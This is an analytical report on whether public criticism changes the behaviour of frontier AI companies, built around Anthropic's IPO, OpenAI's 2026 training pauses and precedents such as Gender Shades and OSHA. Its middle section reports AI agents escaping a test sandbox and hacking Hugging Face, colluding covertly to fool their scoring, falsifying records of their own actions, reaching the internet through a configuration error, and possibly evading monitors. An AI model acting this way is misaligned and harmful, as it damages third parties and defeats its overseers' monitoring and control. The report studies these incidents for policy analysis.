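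The outline also leaves a lot unsettled. "Clear procedures" could mean that an official halts a model at once and argues about it in court later, as Mowshowitz wants, or something close to the original draft. Other critics thought even the strongest reading was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

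### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the three charges in the Center's announcement.

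The first charge is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while offering it to investors as a reason to buy shares. The company's filing with the US financial regulator supports this charge well. Mint reports that Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and called this a potential competitive advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Amodei would answer that Anthropic can influence the industry only if it is one of the leading companies. The signatories can accept that this is why Anthropic is racing and still object to it doing so.

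The second charge, that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges, refers mainly to the pause pledge it dropped in February. The charge is correct in substance, but the statement's claim that the company did this "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation of why it had abandoned the old one.

The third charge concerns lobbying. The Center says that Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight. The company's record offers evidence for both sides. In 2024 it asked California legislators to narrow SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53, and then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Anthropic also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large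 developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The leaked federal bill is the best recent evidence for the charge, though Anthropic had by then promised to change part of it.

At least 80 people had signed the statement when The National reported on it in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They include Oliver Hart, who had also signed the letter against OpenAI's plan, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The heads of several groups that come up often in this subject also signed: Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Two more surprising signatories are Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build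 AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face and a prominent advocate of openly available models.

Hendrycks presented this breadth as a strength, since people who "disagree on almost everything" had recognised the same danger. I'm less sure, because the signatories seem to mean different things when they condemn "self-serving regulation". Safety campaigners presumably mean that Anthropic wants rules that are too weak, whereas accelerationists tend to think it wants rules strict enough to crush smaller competitors. Anthropic could not satisfy one group without confirming the other's suspicions. Several signatories also have commercial reasons to dislike the company. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI firm, and Hendrycks has advised xAI.

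Two prominent critics, Nathan Calvin and Stuart Russell (who grades Anthropic for the AI Safety Index), were not on the list of signatories as of 18 November, though they may not have been asked to sign. Calvin had told Anthropic exactly which clauses he objected to and got an answer about them. The MisAnthropic signatories made no specific request, so it is hard to say what the company could have done to comply.

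Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reported that Amodei rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq the next day with protesters outside, and promised that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". His essay of 30 November addresses the first charge by proposing that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. But he had called for a slower pace in September, and Cimino had promised policies on it in October. Twelve days is also a short time to design such a rule from scratch. The statement may have affected how Amodei presented the idea, but it probably wasn't the source of it.

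### What the share price can and can't show

The signatories were really addressing investors. Tegmark urged anyone considering buying shares to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". If investors had listened, Anthropic would have struggled to sell its shares or had to accept a lower price.

It did neither. On the evening of 18 November, the company set the price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested. According to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), demand also led it to increase the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports a first-day closing price of $97.17 and quotes an analyst's estimate that investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available.

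News reports give different totals for the money raised, mostly because they count different things. The offering sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. Anthropic sold about 956 million of these and existing shareholders sold the rest, so the company received roughly $79 billion before fees. A total of $107.3 billion includes a separate private sale of $26 billion in shares to technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a possible $93.5 billion, which excludes the private sale but assumes that the offering's banks use their option to buy another 147 million shares.

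These figures rule out a large effect, since investors did not abandon the offering and the public warning did not leave Anthropic short of money. They don't rule out a smaller one, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the statement.

A smaller effect would have been almost impossible to detect. Orders were six times the supply, so even if half the demand had disappeared, Anthropic would still have had orders for three times the shares on offer. The share price also moved too much to isolate any one influence. The shares opened at $111.50 and lost about 13 percent by the close, on a day when the Nasdaq 100 fell by just over 2 percent. ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) reported on 18 November that Anthropic was considering a price of up to $85. The final price was $2 lower, a difference worth nearly $2 billion across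 the offering, but this is weak evidence of an effect because companies often settle below the highest price they discuss.

The timing further weakened the test. Investors had been placing orders for weeks, and the statement came out only hours before Anthropic fixed the price. It also contained little that a careful investor didn't already know. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge nine months earlier, and its plans for self-improving AI were in a filing available to investors since October. If those facts worried investors, the price already reflected that. An investor might even have read the first charge as good news, since a company that leads the race to self-improving AI could make its shareholders very rich if nothing goes wrong.

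An organisation that wants to influence a company through its investors would therefore do better to publish something new earlier, before buyers have committed. With Anthropic, the best moment may have passed. The Irish Times put the company's cash at about $230 billion after the sale and reported that it probably won't sell new shares again for the foreseeable future. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company for as long as they stay. Unhappy shareholders can still sell, which would lower the value of employees' shares, but they have little power to make Anthropic change course.

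## Did outside warnings bring about the training pauses of 2026?

Most of the concessions described so far required little of companies. OpenAI made a much bigger sacrifice in August and September 2026, when it stopped training some of its most capable models, first for two weeks and then for 11 days. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused any of its AI development over safety. Critics had argued in July that OpenAI's own rules required it to halt, so the pauses could look like the critics' biggest success.

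But the pauses also followed a serious accident. In July, AI agents escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, finds that its agents were responsible and says so publicly |
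| July, after the attack | Staff of several frontier developers publish a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 25 July | Encode, the Midas Project and others say the models appear to have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level |
| 7 August | OpenAI says its unreleased model Astra may be Critical and pauses some work on it |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research publish their own |
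| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 7 or 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown and Sam Altman agrees |
| 20 September | OpenAI's second pause begins |
| Late September | News reports say OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 15 October | Anthropic says METR staff have begun work inside the company |
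| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four evaluators |

### Had OpenAI's model reached "Critical"?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

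Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the unreleased model behind the attack looked "awfully like" a Critical one, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the rule supported the charge, though he saw a weakness in it because the agents might not have exploited the most severe kinds of flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer the question and promised a report after its review.

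The critics have a stronger case under the second definition. OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the agents chose both the target and the method. But the definition covers what a single model can do, and roughly 700 agents took part. METR later concluded that the agents together did things they could not have done alone. About 95 percent were copies of the same unreleased model, so OpenAI could reasonably have attributed the attack to that model or treated it as a case it had not anticipated when writing its rule.

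OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. It confirmed a High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part, but gave no rating for the model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI had by then deactivated and encrypted that model, which gave the critics roughly the halt they wanted for it but did not settle whether they were right. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was unimpressed, and in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* he compared the announcement to a press release from Jurassic Park saying "we have shot the raptor responsible".

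The August pause was also only partial. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller runs continued, and OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI finally rated a model, Astra, as Critical and announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. The rating was supposed to start a halt, but OpenAI published it as a halt was ending. OpenAI can say that it followed the framework, since it had held back parts of Astra's development while it built the safeguards. Outsiders could not check how much of the work had really stopped.

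### What the outside investigators could examine

On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team could examine seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, including which models took part, why they acted as they did, and whether they cooperated or hid what they were doing.

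The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the agents' unauthorised communication in training since May and a second break-in, in which agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems by 19 July. Kokotajlo and other researchers told NPR that the second break-in was "much more concerning" than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not bring in outsiders to investigate it.

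The investigators could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of individual agents' work. After they pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, for a total of about 1,300. The company could remove non-public information from the report, but not the description of the scope and terms. METR said that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

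METR accepted no payment, only free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, which it needed because the records were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. The team did not catch it lying but was not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

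Even so, the investigators counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated when OpenAI meant to keep them apart. They also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first suggested that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but they already had a way to produce answers. In about 7 percent of the records, agents had falsified some of their own recorded actions.

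OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agreed that many agents already had the answers, and METR said its findings had partly informed OpenAI's report. OpenAI added facts outside the investigators' scope. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and the monitoring it had since introduced would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. However, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

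The outside review probably improved OpenAI's understanding of the attack, but there is little sign that it changed the repairs. OpenAI attributed none of them to METR or Redwood and had announced most of them a week earlier. Two days after the reports came out, OpenAI restarted its largest training run.

The same two groups seem to have had more effect with a separate pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they disclosed in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified this. A repair made in response to a specific finding is fairly good evidence of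 influence, and the groups could make the finding only because OpenAI had given them access.

### From a resignation to a second pause

Coxon's resignation shifted the debate from an accident at one company to the pace of the whole industry. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and said neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was among the colleagues who endorsed his view. Nolan reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

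Kokotajlo, who now runs a safety organisation, said he had advised Coxon before the resignation, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). An outside critic had therefore contributed, at least as an adviser, to the year's most influential warning from inside a company.

Within a week Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slower development of advanced models. He promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

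About eight days later, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. In response, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

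### Which cause fits best?

Of the possible causes of the pauses, the incidents themselves pass the five tests most easily. OpenAI began stopping its model tests on 19 July, six days before Fortune published the charge that its models were Critical. It named the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the August pause and the model's internet access as the reason for the September one. It also took measures that match the failures, isolating its test environments more strictly and extending its monitoring, which now uses extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of that used by the activity it monitors.

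The dates on which OpenAI restarted training point the same way. It resumed its largest run two days after the reports on the attack, and resumed training again two days after AI executives signed a safety accord at the White House. A company that had paused mainly to improve its image would probably have waited until the public was paying less attention. (OpenAI did wait three weeks to announce the October restart, so it was not indifferent to publicity.)

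OpenAI told reporters in August that its safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", probably meaning that Astra's hacking ability would have required them anyway. That ability is a second cause, but it too came from inside the company, which had discovered it in its own tests.

The evidence that employees caused the pauses is weaker. The staff letter, which more than 1,300 people had signed by September, appeared before OpenAI announced its first pause. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training "partly in response" to such concerns, but she quotes nobody at either company confirming it. The signers also asked for tools to coordinate a slowdown, not for a pause by one company. The letter does seem to have affected how OpenAI described its pause. The company said it was "pacing model development", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for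 "tools for coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries".

Coxon resigned too late to influence the August pause. He may have made executives quicker to stop training in September. But OpenAI had paused in August without that pressure, and a model escaping onto the internet two months after the Hugging Face attack was reason enough to pause again.

Warnings from outside organisations came early enough that they could have influenced OpenAI's pause, but OpenAI only partly did what they wanted. Encode and the Midas Project wanted it to treat a model as Critical and have suitable safeguards before continuing. Two weeks later OpenAI did roughly that, but for a different model, Astra, and because of new test results. The critics may have made it harder for OpenAI to rate Astra only High, since people were now watching how it applied the threshold. No one at OpenAI has said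 so, and the company would probably have paused without the criticism.

Outsiders had more effect on what the public learned. In early September, independent researchers reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had been using a German website to communicate, and that the company appeared to have known and not disclosed it. Later that month Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It had been reviewing that activity since July and might have notified them anyway, but researchers had shown that outsiders could uncover incidents it did not disclose.

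Governments did little to cause the pauses. President Trump dismissed talk of AI's danger to humanity as a "HOAX". By mid-September, more than 15 states and Senator Josh Hawley had opened investigations into OpenAI, but investigators start by demanding information rather than a halt to training. Analysts told the Associated Press that the companies wanted to impress investors and influence future rules before the midterm elections. Those motives could help explain why their chief executives called so publicly for a slowdown. They explain OpenAI's two-week pause in August less well, because the company disclosed it only after it had ended.

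### The promise to admit evaluators

Outside organisations deserve more credit for one promise that came out of the crisis, Amodei's offer of access for outside evaluators. An accident gives a company a reason to repair its systems, but not necessarily to let outsiders watch, and evaluators had been arguing for this kind of access before he offered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) summarises their case. Evaluators have often tested a model only shortly before its release, but its worst behaviour may appear earlier, while the company is using it internally. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and evaluators can't judge these by testing the model alone.

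No test of a finished model could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, for example. Apollo wrote on 29 September that it had spent "the last couple of months" working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so its preparations began before Amodei's essay. The promise also closely matches what evaluators wanted. The incidents probably made executives willing to accept an idea that outsiders had already developed.

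The companies may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules by acting voluntarily. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who used to lead the US government's AI testing agency, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency. They were choosing their own evaluators and writing the terms, which later led to a separate dispute.

Five weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic had begun to do what he promised, though its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was an awkward choice. The two companies had run a joint business group since late 2025, and Anthropic is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had objected in an open letter to evaluators doing other significant business with the companies they evaluate. METR, whose staff had begun work at Anthropic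 by mid-October, is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, another evaluator, and mentioned early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI moved more slowly. Two of the three employees it dismissed in October said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

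In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four evaluators credible choices, but the agreements do not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention his pledge. The accord calls only for companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, so it gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet. In this way the government influenced the outcome, though probably not in the direction safety campaigners wanted. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still keep the larger promise.

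### What remained by December

Both of OpenAI's pauses were short, and the repairs it made during the first were not enough. On 28 August it restarted training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. About three weeks later the research model reached the internet.

During the second pause OpenAI tested its defences more aggressively. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some escaped and got online through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", but OpenAI is the only source for that claim. Alexander Meinke of Apollo had complained to NPR in September that the public was relying on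 developers to investigate such incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that developers were doing neither.

Some restraint continued after the pauses. OpenAI kept its wider monitoring and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. No watchdog's accusation had stopped a planned release in the earlier cases. Around the end of November, Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by more than six weeks, which is longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined.

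## How well has public naming worked where its effect was measured?

The evidence on whether public warnings work on frontier AI companies is weak, because nobody can see what the companies would have done without them. Researchers would normally compare the accused companies with similar ones that nobody had accused, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and critics have accused nearly all of them. New laws also arrived in the same months as the accusations, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

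Researchers in other fields have had better evidence, such as data on hundreds of companies, or cases where an agency followed a fixed rule to decide which offenders to name. Their results give some idea of how large the effect of naming can be and when it fails, but they can't predict how OpenAI will treat its next critic.

### Face recognition before and after an audit

The closest precedent in AI is Gender Shades, an audit of products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of parliamentarians, a set fairly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies their results privately in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018.

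*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the earlier audit had not named. In the table, the error rate is the percentage of faces that a product misclassified. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the product's highest and lowest error rates for any group.

| Company | Named in the audit? | Error rate, 2017 | Error rate, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
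|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6 | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7 | not tested | 31.4 |

The companies named in the Gender Shades audit had all released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, were making mistakes about as often as the named companies had before it. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Frontier developers have almost never credited a watchdog so openly.

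Buolamwini and Gebru picked the three companies partly for their market share, rather than at random. Raji and Buolamwini then added Kairos because it had discussed the audit in public, and Amazon because it was promoting its product to the police. Nobody had tested either company in 2017, so both may also have improved, from an even worse start. Microsoft might have updated its product even if it hadn't been named. But Kairos had read the audit and responded to it, so the comparison may understate the effect of naming.

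Amazon's later results offer a partial check on whether naming worked. Amazon also released a new version after the 2019 paper named it. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested that version on photographs of 80 celebrities and found a gap of 0.5 points. Clarifai, which no auditor had yet named, had a gap of 19.1 points on the same photographs. The celebrity photographs may have been easier than the earlier ones of parliamentarians, so Amazon's fall from 31.4 points is only approximate. The comparison with Clarifai is more reliable because both companies were tested on the same photographs.

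The celebrity test also suggested that the repairs were narrow. When Microsoft's and Amazon's products estimated people's ages to within eight years, accuracy differed between groups by about 29 points for each product. Nobody had publicly audited them on age. Raji and colleagues concluded that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. However, age is harder to estimate than gender, and there was no earlier test to show whether the age gap had also shrunk. Still, a frontier developer could easily respond this narrowly by running only the missing evaluation that a watchdog had noticed.

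Independent retesting mattered too. IBM claimed that its new version misclassified only 3.5 percent of darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers that its product gave with at least 99 percent confidence. A critic who had to rely on IBM's figure would have thought the problem nearly solved. Watchdogs often have to rely on a developer's own claims in system cards, because they can test a released model but not the monitoring that the developer uses internally.

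### Do warnings affect companies that nobody named?

A warning to one company may make its rivals more careful, and anyone who tracks only the accused company will miss that effect. The best measurement of this deterrence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency. In 2009 OSHA began sending local newspapers a press release about any workplace where it had issued penalties of $40,000 or more.

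*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) isolated the effect that publicising one employer's penalty had on other workplaces. OSHA publicised only penalties above a cutoff, so it named a factory with a $41,000 penalty but not one with a $39,000 penalty, though the two had probably behaved much alike. Because such a small difference decided which employers OSHA named, the method comes much closer to a randomised test than the face-recognition study does.

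After an OSHA press release, compliance at other workplaces improved by 73 percent and their employees suffered fewer injuries, according to Duke University, where Johnson works. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to have the same effect as one press release. He found evidence that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association cautions that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect.

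The figure of 210 inspections doesn't apply to frontier AI. OSHA oversees far more workplaces than it can visit, so a press release could reach employers who weren't expecting an inspector. The Midas Project can read every frontier developer's system cards, and the developers already follow each other's disputes. OSHA also named employers only after inspecting and penalising them, and employers who read the press releases knew that it could inspect them too. The nearest equivalent in AI would be publicity for a penalty under SB 53, which would probably worry other developers more than an allegation does.

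Deterrence could still occur among AI companies, though the record so far is discouraging. Critics attacked Google in spring 2025 for publishing a model card three weeks late, and that July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Successful deterrence would be harder to notice, because outsiders have nothing to report when a company publishes on time after seeing a rival criticized.

Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found a similar effect on pollution. They studied environmental ratings from KLD Research & Analytics, a firm that assessed companies' social and environmental conduct for investors. They compared the annual toxic emissions of companies that KLD began to rate between 2001 and 2004 with those of companies it still did not rate. Chicago Booth reports that being rated affected a company's behaviour whether the rating was good or bad. Unrated companies also changed as KLD rated more of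 their peers, perhaps because managers expected their own companies to be rated too.

But this spillover appeared only in highly regulated industries. If AI is similar, scorecards will have more influence on developers that already answer to a regulator, and may have little effect on unregulated companies that no one has graded yet.

### Cheap repairs and quick ones

Security researchers who find a software flaw face much the same choice as a watchdog. They can tell the vendor privately, or they can publish the flaw and let customers put pressure on the vendor. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) studied how disclosure affected the speed of repairs, using records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a centre that receives reports of flaws and passes them on to vendors. Disclosure made vendors 137 percent more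 likely to release a patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. A journal published the final version in 2010 as *An empirical analysis of software vendors' Patch release behavior*.

The size of this effect is open to argument because researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software research, plotted the underlying data from 2001 to 2003, and the curves seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Both results could be right. Arora and colleagues found that vendors repair severe flaws faster, so if researchers tend to keep severe flaws private, a simple plot will make secrecy look more effective than it is. The 29-day estimate depends on how well the analysis allowed for such differences.

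Later work also found publicity less effective. Arjun (2012), in a doctoral dissertation, found that "responsible disclosure", in which a researcher gives the vendor time to prepare a patch before publishing, worked better than publishing everything immediately. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had used. The analysis found that publishing working attack code before a patch existed did not make companies respond faster and gave criminals a head start. Attack code is much more dangerous than a notice that a flaw exists, so this finding is a poor guide to the effects of ordinary warnings, but it is a good reason for a watchdog not to publish instructions for getting past a model's safeguards.

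Gender Shades gave companies about seven weeks' private notice before their names appeared in the press, and this approach seems to have worked well. IBM had results from an updated product ready when the study came out.

A patch is usually a small job compared with postponing a product. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used KLD's environmental ratings to examine how much the cost of improving matters. They predicted that companies with poor ratings would respond most, particularly if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Poorly rated companies did improve more than others, and cheap opportunities to improve accounted for part of the difference. But a company that starts badly has more room to improve and might have done so without a rating, so this study isolates the effect of ratings less well than Johnson's does.

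The prediction fits Meta's recent rise in the AI Safety Index, which Meta achieved partly through paperwork that cost very little compared with training a model.

### When a good rating made companies worse

KLD also rated companies on how much they gave to charity, and this rating backfired. In the early 1990s it began to label companies generous if they gave at least 1.5 percent of their pretax profits. One of KLD's founders hoped that other companies would give more to earn the label.

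Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that companies below the line did not respond. Companies that KLD had called generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2 percent of profits to about 1.5 percent. The two groups had given different amounts for many years before the rating, so the fall was probably not just a return to normal after an unusually generous year.

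Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared looking generous when investors wanted companies to maximise profits. Their fear was reasonable, since analysts and large investors did eventually penalise companies with favourable ratings. This probably explains why KLD's ratings could reduce charity as well as pollution. Regulators and the public wanted less pollution, but many shareholders considered donations a waste of their money.

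Investors in frontier AI might likewise take a high safety grade as a sign that a company is developing AI more slowly than it could. There is no evidence that Anthropic's relatively good grades have put off buyers of its shares. But an organisation that grades companies can't assume that an audience that wants speed will reward caution.

The generous companies' giving fell to almost exactly the level KLD required, which is also suspicious. With a pass mark, a company knows how little it can do and still pass, and xAI's honesty limit may have had the same effect. Letter grades are less vulnerable to this, because people can still ask any company below an A+ why it didn't do better.

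### How much do protests cost shareholders?

Investors can also react to a warning by selling their shares. Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007) studied protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990 that the New York Times had covered. They compared each company's share price after a protest with the price expected from the market as a whole. Prices fell by between 0.4 and 1.0 percent on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Longer articles led to larger falls.

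BYU News adds that neither the size of the crowd nor a call for a boycott made a difference. That is encouraging for watchdogs with one or two employees, which could never draw a large crowd but can write a document that prompts a long article. But protests had less effect on companies that newspapers had already covered heavily, presumably because investors had other information about them, and few companies receive more coverage than OpenAI and Anthropic.

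At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a fall of this size would be 33 to 83 cents a share, too little to notice among the much larger swings of its first day of trading.

King and Soule measured what a protest costs shareholders. In the cost model, their figures help to estimate the loss a company faces if it ignores its critics. They don't measure how often companies comply to avoid that loss, since a company can accept a brief loss without changing anything.

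### Would the same pressure delay a model?

In the cases where naming worked, outsiders could check the fault. Anyone with access to a face-recognition product could count its mistakes, and OSHA's inspectors had documented violations before the agency told the newspapers. None of these studies compared checkable faults with vague ones, so the importance of proof is plausible rather than demonstrated. (Researchers can hardly measure the repair of a fault that nobody can measure.)

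Checking whether a system card is missing is as easy as checking whether a photograph was misclassified. It is much harder to prove that a model is too dangerous to release, and even OpenAI was unsure at first how to rate Astra. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company had complied, as they did with OpenAI's August pause.

The evidence that companies are more likely to make cheap repairs is stronger, because Chatterji and Toffel examined cost directly. The face-recognition companies also had a commercial reason to act, since their repairs made the products more accurate overall. A delay gives a developer a similar benefit only if it prevents an accident, and customers and investors rarely notice when it does.

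The face-recognition companies eventually made a larger concession. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. Gender Shades had been public for more than two years by then, and civil rights groups and a senator had cited it in letters calling for action. But the companies acted only after mass protests for racial equity spread across the United States. Similarly, OpenAI made its largest sacrifice after the attack on Hugging Face, not after a watchdog's charge. In both cases critics had described the danger in advance, but it took a much larger event to get the companies to stop.

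For public naming to work, someone with power over the company also has to care about the harm. The employers in Johnson's study worried about their own workers, who were the people at risk of injury, and King and Soule found that protests about workers or consumers moved share prices most. The people a frontier model might harm are mostly strangers to the company. Its researchers are the nearest equivalent to the factory workers OSHA protects, since some of them believe they are in danger, but many own shares in the company.

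Repeated measurement may be the hardest of these conditions to reproduce. Auditors could test Amazon's product again a year later, but a developer releases a particular model only once. If critics fail to stop the release, testing the model again can't undo it.

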